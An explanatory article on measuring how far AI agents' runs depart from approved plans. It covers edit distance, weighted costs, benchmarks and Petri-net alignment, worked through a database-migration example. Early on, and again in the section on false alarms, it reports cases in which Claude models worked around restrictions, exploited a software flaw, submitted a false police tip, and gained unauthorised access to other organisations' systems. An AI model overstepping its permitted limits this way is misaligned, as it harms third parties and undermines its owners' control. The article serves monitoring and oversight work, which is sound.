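# Measuring how far an agent's run departs from an approved plan

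## Plans, trajectories and distances

Plan monitoring compares what an agent did with what someone authorised it to do. Most of these agents are programs in which a language model picks a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it judges the task finished. The *approved plan* is the set of steps that a person or institution has authorised, along with the order or orders in which they may be taken. A *run* is one execution of the task, and its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of steps, states or positions. *Drift* is any departure of the run from the approved plan, including honest mistakes and sensible adaptations as well as deliberate departures.

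A monitor can measure drift with a *distance*, a number that is zero when two trajectories match in the features being compared and grows as those features differ more. Most of the formulas are older than language models. Edit distance comes from work on strings of symbols, dynamic time warping from speech recognition, and Fréchet distance from the geometry of curves. Analysts of business processes align logs with process models, and planning researchers compare sets of states.

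Recent cases show why such a number would be useful for a language model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, during testing and internal work, the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past the limits of their fetch tool. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also covers, the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submission. Counted in steps, the difference is only one action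 at the end of a run that may otherwise have gone as intended.

The false tip is a harder case for this kind of monitoring. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and it filled in a police form about an unsolved murder. Measuring distance requires a plan with steps, and such a loose instruction gives a monitor very little to compare the run with.

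### A database and six runs

Suppose a company wants to move a customer database to a new server. The database's owner approves six steps, in this order only: back up the database (B), check the backup (C), migrate the data (M), verify the new copy (V), delete the old copy (D) and report (R). The approved plan is B C M V D R, with the deletion due on the evening of the migration. Six runs depart from this plan in different ways.

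| Run | Tool names in order | What differs from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B C M V V D R | The agent verifies the new copy twice |
| 2 | B M V D R | The agent never checks the backup |
| 3 | B C M D V R | The agent deletes the old copy before it verifies the new one |
| 4 | B C M V X D R | The agent exports data (X), which nobody approved |
| 5 | B C M V D R | D deletes a different database |
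| 6 | B C M V D R | D comes two days late |

Run 1 is harmless. Verification only reads the new copy, so a second pass costs a few minutes and changes nothing.

Run 2 may well end with every customer record in place, even though the agent deleted the old copy while relying on a backup that nobody had tested. If the backup was sound, the agent was lucky. Run 3 can also end in exactly the state the plan would have produced. But if the migration went wrong, the agent finds out after the original is gone, and the owner has to restore from the backup and loses whatever customers entered after it was made.

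In run 4 the move itself goes to plan, but the run also leaves a copy of the customer data somewhere the owner did not choose, and no later step undoes this. Run 5 destroys a database that this plan did not back up, and leaves the old copy in place. In run 6 the old copy stays open for two days longer than the owner allowed. During that time, people with old passwords can still read it, and a program that still points to the old address can write orders into it, which D then deletes.

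A run's distance from its plan measures how closely the agent followed the plan, not whether the plan was good. A run can therefore drift without doing harm, or do harm by following a bad plan. The grading rubric in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a study of plans that agents write for themselves, allows for a plan that is "poor but followed faithfully".

### What the record keeps

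A monitor can compare a plan instruction such as "delete the old copy once the new one checks out" with a server log only after both are converted into records of the same form. The *representation* is the choice of which details of each step to record, such as the tool name, arguments, time or resulting state.

The first task is to decide what counts as a step. A backup might take forty separate commands, and someone has to write the rule that groups them into a single B. If the export in run 4 happened in the middle of the backup commands, a careless rule could fold it into B, and X would be lost before any comparison began. The next task is to choose the fields, which must be the same for the plan and the run. If the owner had set no time for the deletion, there would be nothing to compare D's timestamp with, and run 6 could not be counted as late.

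Published systems differ in what they include in each step of a run. *TrajAD* (2026), a framework for finding anomalies in agents' runs, treats each step as a thought, an action and an observation. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026), a method for repairing runs that go wrong, defines a trajectory as a sequence of states, each paired with the action the agent takes in it.

The choice of representation comes before the choice of distance because a distance can only compare what the representation keeps. The monitor computes d(φ(run), φ(plan)), where φ is the representation and d is the distance. If φ turns the run and the plan into the same record, every distance returns zero, because the distance from a record to itself is zero. With tool names alone, run 5 (the wrong database) and run 6 (the late deletion) both become B C M V D R, the same record as the plan, so no distance can detect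 either departure. Adding the arguments of each call separates run 5 from the plan, and adding times separates run 6.

A monitor can also record too much. If it records timestamps to the millisecond, no two runs ever match, and even the most faithful agent appears to drift constantly. A monitor can instead record states, meaning the facts that are true at each moment. The second verification in run 1 changes none of these facts, so the harmless repeat adds nothing to the record. But a state contains only the facts that someone thought to list, so the export in run 4 shows up only if the list includes "a copy of the data exists outside the company".

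The measurement also depends on who writes the record. In run 2, the model might write "the backup looks fine" in its reasoning, and a monitor that accepted this as evidence would count the missing C as done. The rubric in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* requires concrete actions or observations to support each completed step, so a mention in the reasoning text is not enough.

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, using their method, solved 55.8% of a set of shopping tasks when it judged for itself which requirements it had failed to meet, and 98.3% when a rule-based checker supplied the list. The checker came from the benchmark's own scoring, which a deployed monitor would not have, so the higher figure is an upper bound. Even so, the model seems to have been much better at fixing problems than at noticing them on these tasks. The gap was far smaller on travel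 planning, where the composite score was 89.3 without the checker and 96.2 with it.

### When different runs have distance zero

Mathematicians reserve the word *metric* for a distance that meets four conditions for all records x, y and z:

- d(x, x) = 0: a record has no distance from itself.
- If x and y differ, then d(x, y) > 0.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x): the direction of the comparison makes no difference.
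- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z): a detour through y is never shorter than the direct way. This is the triangle inequality.

A monitor's distance often fails the condition that different things have a positive distance. The representation can cause this, as with runs 5 and 6, but a measure can also discard information that the record holds. For example, a crude measure that compares only which tool names occur at least once returns zero for run 1, which repeats V, and for run 3, which deletes early, although both records visibly differ from the plan. A *blind spot* is a kind of change to a run that leaves a given distance at zero.

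A third reason is that a plan may permit its steps in several orders. The monitor can then measure the distance from the run to the nearest permitted sequence, which is the minimum of d(run, p) over all sequences p that the plan allows. Two runs that follow different permitted orders both correctly get a distance of zero.

Whether it matters that a measure fails to detect some departures depends on the task. A measure that ignores repeated steps would be useful for a database migration, where the agent may verify its work more than once, but in an accounts department it would miss an invoice that the agent paid twice.

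Symmetry may be worth giving up when the measure is used for monitoring. Leaving out a safety check is usually worse than adding one, and a measure that penalizes omissions more than additions gives a different number if the plan and the run are swapped. This causes no problems as long as everyone agrees which input is the plan and which is the run.

By the triangle inequality, if today's run is within 2 of yesterday's, and yesterday's is within 1 of the plan, then today's is within 3 of the plan. Small differences can add up in the same way when a monitor compares each run only with the one before. If the first run is 1 away from the plan and each later run is 1 away from its predecessor, the tenth may be 10 away from the plan, even though no single comparison showed a large difference. The monitor therefore has to compare each run with the approved plan.

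### Length, thresholds and false alarms

Long runs have more differences than short ones. *Normalisation* corrects for this by dividing the distance by a length, usually the length of the plan, the run or the longer of the two. The result can be read as differences per step, and a monitor can use it across tasks of very different sizes.

Dividing by length makes one unapproved export count a hundred times less in a plan of 600 steps than in a plan of six, although the customers whose data was exported are harmed just as much. If a measure ignores repeated steps but divides by the length of the run, each harmless repeat lowers the score of everything else in the run. Dividing by the plan's length avoids this, but the score can then exceed 1. Normalisation may also break the triangle inequality, because a long intermediate record shrinks its distances to both of the other records.

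The *threshold* is the distance above which the monitor raises an alarm. Changes that the measure counts but that stay below the threshold are *slack*. Some slack is necessary because agents adapt, for example by retrying a tool call that timed out. A lower threshold catches more drift but also produces more false alarms. Adjusting the threshold only helps if the measure scores harmful departures higher than harmless ones. If run 1 scores as high as run 4, no threshold can allow run 1's repeated verification and still stop run 4's export.

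One remedy is to keep harmless waste out of the distance. Zhang and colleagues score a run by adding three terms: failure to reach the goal, divergence D between the planned and executed trajectories, and a cost C equal to the number of tool calls. The extra V in run 1 then raises C by one, whatever its effect on D, and an owner can accept extra tool calls without also accepting drift from the plan.

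Because harmful runs are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. In an invented example, one run in 10,000 drifts harmfully, and a monitor catches 99% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million runs, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is real.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. To look for more, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The scan was deliberately broad and did not measure distance from a plan, so 2% is not a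 false-alarm rate for drift. But a monitor that flagged the same share of runs would need a second stage, because 9.2 million transcripts are too many for people to read.

An earlier, narrower scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because the search that assembled the transcripts had left out a set of runs with internet access. Adjusting a monitor's threshold cannot help it detect incidents in runs it never receives.

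### Finished runs and prefixes

After R, a monitor has the whole trajectory and can judge it once. A live monitor has only a *prefix*, the part of the run recorded so far. If it compares the prefix B C M with the complete plan, it finds three steps missing only because the agent hasn't finished.

The fair comparison is with a prefix of the plan. Zhang and colleagues write the first point of divergence as

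i* = min { i : D(τ<sub>&lt;i</sub>, τ̂<sub>&lt;i</sub>) ≥ T },

where τ is the planned trajectory, τ̂ the executed one, the subscript keeps only the steps before i, and T is the threshold. In words: lengthen both prefixes one step at a time and stop when the divergence reaches T. Equal lengths suit a run that keeps pace with its plan. Run 1 falls a step behind at the second V, and from there a monitor does better to look for whichever prefix of the plan lies closest.

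In operation, PIVOT works in the other direction, starting from a requirement that the run has failed to meet and tracing back to the earliest step that the evidence contradicts. It keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. This is sensible for a travel itinerary, but in run 3 the earliest bad step is the deletion, and rewriting the later steps does not restore the old copy.

Judging prefixes is therefore most justified where steps are irreversible, but cost is another reason to do it. Programming agents may skip validation or repeat actions, and *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) proposes a live monitor for them. The paper criticizes methods that wait until the run ends, give the entire trajectory to an advising model and run the agent again, because this is expensive and the agent may still fail to recover.

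A monitor that checks only periodically can detect a deviation too late to stop it. *TrajAD* validates the trajectory periodically and lets the agent continue if all the steps so far are valid. A check after every third step would examine run 3 at M and next at R, two steps after the deletion. Even a check after every step comes too late if the log records only completed calls. To stop run 3, or the wrong deletion in run 5, the monitor has to judge the agent's proposed call before the tool executes it.

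A prefix is also ambiguous in ways that a finished run is not. After B M, the agent in run 2 may have skipped the backup check or only postponed it. After V V, the agent in run 1 may be careful or may be entering a loop, and *TrajAD* treats the line between complex reasoning and a redundant loop as often unclear. In run 6, no new step arrives for two days after V, so the prefix stays at B C M V, which matches the plan exactly. A monitor that runs only when the agent acts needs a separate timer to detect this delay before the late deletion arrives.

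## Edit distance on an agent's tool calls

With one letter for each tool call, the plan and the six runs of the database migration become short strings, and a standard measure of the difference between two strings is the *Levenshtein distance*. It is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. *Edit distance* is a broader term that also covers measures that allow other edits or weight them differently. In turning the plan into the run, a deletion is a planned step that the agent left out, an insertion is a step that it added, and a substitution is a call to a different tool from the one planned.

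### Filling in the table

A program finds the smallest number of edits by comparing prefixes. Let E(i, j) be the distance between the first i steps of the plan and the first j steps of the run. If one of the prefixes is empty, every step in the other costs one edit:

E(i, 0) = i and E(0, j) = j.

Every other value follows from three that the program already has:

E(i, j) = min { E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1, E(i−1, j−1) + s },

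where s is 0 if step i of the plan and step j of the run use the same tool, and 1 if they don't. The three options are that the agent left out step i of the plan, that it added step j of the run, or that the two steps belong together, as a match or a substitution. Here is the full table for run 3, in which the agent deletes the old copy before verifying the new one. The plan runs down the side and the run along the top.

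| | start | B | C | M | D | V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **M** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **V** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **R** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The zeros continue down the diagonal for as long as the run follows the plan, and the distance is the 2 in the bottom right corner. Tracing the choices back from that corner gives an *alignment*, a pairing of the plan's steps with the run's steps. Three alignments give a distance of 2 here. The agent may have made two substitutions, performed D too early, or performed V too late, and the owner can't tell from the distance which step was out of place.

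A live monitor can use the same table. Each column compares the run so far with every prefix of the plan, so the smallest number in the column is the distance to the nearest prefix. In run 3 this minimum is 0 up to M and becomes 1 at D. A monitor that adds the column for a proposed call before the tool executes it would therefore detect the early deletion in time to stop it. But the minimum would also be 1 at the second V in run 1.

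### Equal scores for unequal departures

Comparing only tool names gives the six runs edit distances of 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The repeated verification, the skipped backup check and the unapproved export each count as one edit, so no threshold can separate them. The wrong target in run 5 and the delay in run 6 add no edits.

Run 3 has the highest score, but only because moving a step takes two edits, however far it moves. If an agent deleted the database first and then went through the rest of the plan, giving D B C M V R, there would be nothing left to back up. This run also has a distance of 2, since one edit removes D from the front and another puts it back before R. A monitor that uses only this number can't distinguish this run from one that deletes the database one step early.

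### Partial credit for the right tool

Including the arguments of each call is the obvious remedy for run 5, but someone then has to decide how much a wrong argument costs. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, chose half an edit. They were training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on tasks with invented arithmetic tools, and for each task a program had generated the correct trajectory. Half of the model's reward came from rule checks on the run, a quarter from the final answer, and a quarter from the edit distance to the correct trajectory. Their costs are:

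- 0 for the same tool with the same arguments
- 0.5 for the same tool with different arguments
- 1 for a different tool
- 1 for an insertion or a deletion

The reward is exp(−d), where d is the edit distance, so it is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as d grows. In the worked example, the model should call tool_a with x = 1 and then tool_b with y = 2. Instead it calls tool_a with x = 9, makes an unnecessary call to tool_c, and then calls tool_b correctly. The wrong argument adds 0.5 to the distance and the extra call adds 1, for a total of 1.5 and a reward of about 0.22.

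With these costs, run 5 scores 0.5 because D calls the right tool on the wrong target, while run 1 still scores 1. Deleting the wrong database is therefore treated as half as serious as verifying the right one twice, and it gets a closeness reward of 0.61 rather than 0.37. The difference in total reward is only about 0.06, which the rule checks and the final answer could easily outweigh. Run 6 still scores 0 because the date of a call isn't one of its arguments.

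The reduced penalty makes sense in training because a model that has picked the right tool has solved part of the problem, and a partial reward lets it learn from an attempt that would otherwise look like a complete failure. In Elkoussy and Perez's experiment, the average closeness reward on validation tasks rose from 0.301 to 0.782. Since the smallest possible error adds 0.5 to the edit distance, an imperfect run can receive a reward of at most 0.61, so at least 44% of the runs must have matched the correct trajectory exactly by the end. The reduced penalty is less suitable for monitoring, because it is 0.5 whether the error is a typo in a report's title or the wrong database.

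### Swaps, weights and length

A common variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, adds a fourth edit that swaps two neighbouring symbols and has a weight of 1. It suits typing errors, where two letters in the wrong order are usually one slip. With this edit, run 3's distance falls from 2 to 1, and the early deletion scores no higher than the harmless repeat. Raising the swap's weight helps only up to 2, because above that the program will use two substitutions instead.

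The weights of the other edits can also be chosen. Bringmann and Künnemann (2015), in *Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping*, describe edit distance with four weights: for deleting a symbol from the first string, deleting a symbol from the second, a match and a substitution. Levenshtein's weights are 1, 1, 0 and 1. If the first string is the plan and the second is the run, separate deletion weights let an owner penalize a missing step more than an extra one. The distance is useless if a substitution has the same weight as a match, because Bringmann and Künnemann show that the result then depends only on the lengths of the two strings. For example, if both weights were 0, six exports in a row would score 0 against the six-step plan.

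Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, weighted edits by how similar the tools were. They were generating test tasks for agents and wanted to group similar tool sequences so that they could pick one from each group. When every edit counted as 1, sequences that differed in important ways often ended up in the same group. They therefore gave a weight of 0.33 to replacing a tool with one of similar function, such as a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights. Replacing a tool with another of the same type, such as one that writes data with another that does, counted as 0.66, and every other edit counted as 1. These weights made the groups more coherent. But similar tools can carry different risks. If the migration agent exported the data instead of sending its report, and both tools counted as writing, the replacement would add 0.66 to the distance,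 while an extra verification would add 1.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights insertions and deletions by the tool's importance in a graph of tool dependencies. The paper uses this to score plans for analysing satellite images, where most steps need the output of earlier ones. This weighting would work less well for a safety check such as C, the backup check. The migration doesn't use C's result, so a weight based on how many later steps need a tool's output would give skipping C one of the smallest penalties.

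The owner of the database could set the weights by hand. Suppose that any missing step adds 5 to the distance, an extra V adds 0.1, any other extra call adds 10, and a deletion with the wrong target adds 10. Calling the wrong tool counts as one missing step and one extra step. The table compares these invented weights with the other versions. The normalised column shows the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the plan or the run, whichever is longer.

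| Run | Levenshtein | Normalised | Swap costs 1 | Elkoussy and Perez | Owner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: verifies twice | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2: skips the backup check | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3: deletes before verifying | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 4: exports data | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5: deletes the wrong database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 6: deletes two days late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

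With the owner's weights, a threshold of 1 lets run 1 through and stops runs 2 to 5. Run 6 still needs a timer. Run 3 scores 5.1 because the edits with the lowest total weight treat V as missing from its place (5) and then as an extra step later (0.1). Treating D as the misplaced step would total 15. If the owner had also given a low weight to leaving out V, run 3 would have scored low too, although nobody had decided that early deletion was acceptable. So it's worth testing a set of weights on bad runs before relying on it. The owner also has to set a default weight for tools she hasn't thought of, and a high default is safer than a low one.

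Dividing by length gives odd results even in a short plan. The export scores slightly less than the skipped check, 0.14 against 0.17, only because the extra call made the run longer. In a 600-step plan with a threshold of 0.1, an agent could skip 60 steps, possibly including the backup check, without raising an alarm. The exponential reward avoids this problem because each further edit multiplies it by 0.37, however long the plan is. But it is too strict on long runs, where a dozen small differences bring the score close to 0. A monitor could keep the normalised score for routine drift and set a separate limit on the raw number of edits to steps the owner considers critical.

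### Edit distance in agent benchmarks

Benchmark designers have used edit distance on tool calls since at least 2023. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) asked models to list the tools a request would need, with their parameters, and scored chains of tools by normalised edit distance. GPT-4 had the lowest distances: 39.70% when the tools were AI models from the Hugging Face library, 28.93% when they were multimedia tools, and 38.69% when they were everyday services such as shopping.

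Shen and colleagues scored the parameters separately, using F1, an accuracy measure that reaches 100 when nothing is missing or wrong. For chains of everyday services, GPT-4 scored 97.06 on the choice of tools and 97.23 on the names of the parameters, but 70.67 when the parameter values also had to be right. So errors like the one in run 5 were fairly common for that model, and an edit distance on tool names counts none of them.

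*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) used edit distance on calls that agents made in a simulated environment. Ten models handled 381 travel-planning requests, such as finding a place to stay. In the main experiment, each request takes five steps in a fixed order, and each step has its own tool with a random price between 15 and 25. Composite tools carry out several consecutive steps in one call, for roughly the sum of the separate prices. No single tool can do all five steps, so there are 15 ways to divide them into calls, all of which lead to the same answer. The agent knows the prices. The reference trajectory is the cheapest of the 15, found with a shortest-path algorithm.

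| Model (five-step tasks) | Normalised edit distance | Exact match with reference | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.31% | 95.52% | 92.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.98% | 83.73% | 94.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.28% | 59.84% | 93.58% |
| GPT-4o | 68.12% | 13.65% | 90.29% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The results are still useful because they show that distance had little to do with whether the answer was correct. GPT-4o's calls were about twenty times as far from the reference as GPT-5's, yet its answers were correct almost as often. On eight-step tasks, where the steps can be divided in 127 ways, GPT-5's distance rose to 18.70%, but its share of correct answers barely changed, at 91.60%.

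The averages also don't show how departures are distributed across runs. GPT-5's average distance was 3.31%, but 95.52% of its runs had a distance of zero, so the remaining 4.48% must have averaged about 74%. When GPT-5 departed from the cheapest path, it usually took a largely different one. An institution that reviewed only a monthly average could not tell many small departures from a few large ones, so it should look at the individual scores as well.

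Qian and colleagues removed failed tool calls before computing the distance because they wanted to measure planning separately from the ability to use tools. That is reasonable for their purpose, but about a fifth of GPT-4o's calls were invalid, and none of these affected its edit distance. A monitor should keep failed calls as steps, because a failed call can still be a departure from the plan. If the migration agent attempted the export and the server refused, a record without failed calls would match the plan exactly.

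It also helps to report edit distance alongside other scores. *GRAFT* (2026), which presents a method for planning tool use, reports a normalised distance, an exact-match score and an F1 score that ignores order. Run 3 would get a perfect F1 and a distance of 0.33, which suggests that the agent used the right tools in the wrong order. Run 4 has a lower distance, but its F1 is below perfect because X isn't in the plan.

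### Correct runs that differ from the reference

The main objection to all of these scores is that a task can have many correct solutions, while the reference is only one of them. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the cheapest path uses two composite tools and costs 83.40. The agent reaches the same goal with three other tools, at a cost of 84.33. The two trajectories have no tool in common, so the normalised distance is 1.0, the maximum, even though the agent's run costs only about 1% more.

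A short edit distance can also mislead. *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on geographic data, reports how many of the required operations each agent performed. Agents that performed more of them also solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.99 across models), but the agents tested performed 68 to 83% of the operations and solved only 12 to 33% of the tasks. The benchmark therefore ranks agents by their output and uses closeness to the reference as a diagnostic. *GISAgentBench* argues that a proper trajectory metric would have to define which trajectories count as equivalent, since independent steps can occur in any order and some operations are interchangeable.

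*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reference with a list, for each task, of the effects a correct run must produce, the tools that can produce each one, and any effects that must not occur. A run passes if it produces the required effects in an order that respects their dependencies, and extra calls don't count against it. Of 4,651 required tool effects, 15.5% accept more than one tool, and one accepts twelve. Run 1 would pass under this scheme, and so would run 4, unless someone had listed the export as forbidden.

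Their scorer still rejects some good runs. It replays recorded responses, so a call that the reference run never made returns an error, and a run that takes a truly new route fails. When human annotators reviewed 750 results from one model, they agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of all verdicts. Most of the disagreements were therefore over runs that the scorer had failed, which would be false alarms in a monitor.

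How much the objection matters depends on what the reference is for. In a benchmark, the reference is an example of a solution, and an agent that finds another one has done nothing wrong. An approved plan is also a limit on what the agent may do. If the agent backs up the database with a different tool, the result may be just as good, but the owner may have had reasons for her choice, such as where the tool stores its files. She should at least be told about the change. If she doesn't mind which of two tools the agent uses, she can say so in advance, and the monitor can record both as B before comparing the run with the plan. This works for interchangeable tools but not for steps she would accept in either order, because Levenshtein distance compares the run with one fixed sequence.

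## Alignment with plans that allow several orders

Suppose the database owner now lets the agent check the backup (C) and migrate the data (M) in either order, as long as it does both after B and before V. This permits two sequences, B C M V D R and B M C V D R. An agent that follows the second is doing what she approved, but its Levenshtein distance from the original plan is 2, the same as for run 3, which deletes the old copy before verifying the new one.

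If a plan allows only two sequences, a monitor could measure the run's distance to each and keep the smaller number. But ten independent steps have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a plan with a loop permits infinitely many sequences. *Process mining*, the study of business processes through the logs they leave, has a method called alignment that finds the nearest sequence without listing them all. Alignment is used in *conformance checking*, the branch of process mining that compares recorded runs with a process model. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) describes it as the state of the art in conformance checking.

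### The plan as a Petri net

A *Petri net* is a diagram with two kinds of node. *Transitions* stand for steps, and *places* hold tokens that show how far a run has got. A step can happen only when every place leading into it holds a token. It then removes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place that it leads to. The owner's new plan becomes this net:

| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
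|---|---|---|
| B | start | backup unchecked, data unmoved |
| C | backup unchecked | backup checked |
| M | data unmoved | data moved |
| V | backup checked, data moved | copy verified |
| D | copy verified | old copy deleted |
| R | old copy deleted | end |

A run begins with one token in "start" and is complete when the only token left is in "end". Since B produces two tokens, the agent can do C and M in either order. V needs a token from each branch, so the agent can't verify the new copy until it has finished both C and M.

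### An alignment by hand

An alignment goes through the run and the net together, using three kinds of move:

- In a *synchronous move*, the run and the net take the same step.
- In a *log move*, the run takes a step and the net stays where it is. The agent did something extra.
- In a *model move*, the net takes a step that is missing from the run.

The standard cost function assigns 0 to a synchronous move and 1 to each of the other two. Some nets also have *silent* transitions, which move tokens but don't correspond to any recorded step. These have a cost of 0 too. The *optimal alignment* is the one with the lowest total cost.

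Suppose an agent migrates before checking the backup and deletes the old copy before verifying the new one. Its run is B M C D V R.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run** | B | M | C | D | V | – | R |
| **Net** | B | M | C | – | V | D | R |

The first three steps match. When the run reaches D, the net has no token in "copy verified", so D becomes a log move. V then matches, and a model move adds the D that the net requires before R. The total cost is 2, which is the minimum. The cost can't be 0 because the owner doesn't permit this run. It can't be 1 because the run and both permitted sequences have six steps, so every extra step must be balanced by a missing one.

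Without the gap, the bottom row is B M C V D R, the permitted sequence closest to the run. The alignment cost is therefore the edit distance, without substitutions, to the nearest permitted sequence. A call to the wrong tool counts as one extra step and one missing step, so it adds 2. If the owner still allowed only the original order, the same run would have an alignment cost of 4.

*Fitness* turns the cost into a score between 0 and 1. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, define it for a single run as

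fitness = 1 − (cost of the optimal alignment) / (cost in the worst case),

where the worst case is that nothing matches. Here that would take six log moves and six model moves, so the fitness is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83.

The owner can change the costs, as she could with edit distance. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that treat some steps as milestones and add a very large penalty for skipping them, which would suit the backup check. Runs 5 and 6 still have an alignment cost of 0, because the net contains only tool names.

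### Token replay

An older method, *token replay*, plays the run on the net one step at a time. As *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) explains, the replay gets stuck when a step lacks a token, so the program inserts the missing token and carries on. At the end it counts the tokens left over. The usual score is

fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p),

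where m, c, r and p are the numbers of missing, consumed, remaining and produced tokens.

In B M C D V R, where the deletion D comes too early, the replay program inserts a token so that D can happen, and the token that V later produces is never used. With one token missing, one remaining, eight consumed and eight produced, the fitness is 0.875. Run 2, which skips the backup check, gets 0.857, so replay ranks it as the worse departure. Alignment reverses the order, with 0.83 for the early deletion and 0.91 for the skipped check. An owner who switched methods would have to set a new threshold.

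The replay score also depends on how the net is drawn. *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) notes that token fitness changes with the density of silent transitions. One extra silent transition in the migration net would raise the early deletion's token fitness from 0.875 to 0.89, even though the plan would permit the same sequences and the alignment score would not change.

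### Melanoma check-ups in Vienna

Hospitals have used these methods to compare patients' care with medical guidelines. In *Process Mining and Conformance Checking of Long Running Processes*, Rinner, Helm and colleagues (2018) studied 1,023 patients who began melanoma follow-up at the Medical University of Vienna between January 2010 and June 2017, with about ten recorded events each. The guideline calls for ten years of check-ups. Stage I patients should have them every six months for five years and then every year, and patients in higher stages should have them twice as often.

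The hospital's log gave every check-up the same name, so a program couldn't identify which appointment a patient had missed. Rinner and colleagues assigned each visit to the nearest scheduled period and named it after that period, so a missed check-up appeared as a missing step. But they also merged visits within the same period, which removed extra check-ups from the record.

The hospital lost track of 665 patients, or 65%, before the end of the study, though some may have changed clinics. The most common sequence, with 148 patients, was a single check-up with nothing after it. Average fitness was still 98.4%, and the single-check-up sequence scored 98.8%.

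The default penalties explain much of this. The software assigned a penalty of 2 to a missing event and 3 to an unexpected one. If a patient returned after a long absence, treating the return visit as a mistake gave a lower total penalty than counting all the missed appointments. Since the longest gap was 19 visits, Rinner and colleagues changed the penalties to 1 for a missing event and 20 for an unexpected one. They also removed the penalty for the "lost to follow-up" event, so a patient who disappeared was penalized only for the missing "still in follow-up" event at the end.

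These costs corrected the diagnosis but probably inflated the scores. In the most common sequence, four recorded events at 20 each add 80 to the worst-case cost, so a single missing event lowers the score by only about 1.2 percentage points, matching the reported 98.8%. A reader who saw only the average would think almost everyone had followed the guideline.

The link between fitness and survival depended on which patients were included. Among 246 patients followed for more than two years, five-year survival was about 5% higher in the third with the highest fitness than in the third with the lowest. The relationship reversed when Rinner and colleagues added patients with shorter follow-up. High fitness is easier to achieve over a short follow-up, and many of those patients had short follow-up because they died early.

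Another hospital study shows how much the results depend on the process model. Yang, Sarcevic and colleagues (2018), in *An approach to automatic process deviation detection in a time-critical clinical process*, used video to record what teams did in 95 emergency treatments of injured children. In the first 24, their program flagged 573 deviations, and 73% were false alarms. Some came from coding errors or limits of the algorithm, and others from differences between the model ("work as imagined") and normal practice ("work as done"). After repairs, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 98.5%. The program then found 1,060 deviations across all 95 treatments: 538 errors of commission, 294 omissions and 228 steps at the wrong time. An owner who writes a plan for an agent should expect to make similar repairs, and also has to decide whether each common departure is acceptable.

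### Permissive plans and precision

Widening the plan is the easiest way to get rid of false alarms. In the extreme case, a net could allow the six migration steps in any order, any number of times. Every run made up of those steps would then have a fitness of 1, including D B C M V R, which deletes the database before backing it up. Only a step outside the six, such as the export in run 4, would lower the fitness.

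Process miners therefore report *precision* beside fitness. Precision is low when a model permits much more than the log contains. In *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) take the point before each recorded event, count the different next steps that occur in the log after the same beginning, and divide by the number that the model allows. Precision is the average of these ratios. The net that allows everything has six options at every point, so its precision with a log of one run is 1/6, or 0.17. The owner's net has a choice only after B, so its precision is 0.92 with a log of one run in the original order and 1 with a log that contains both orders.

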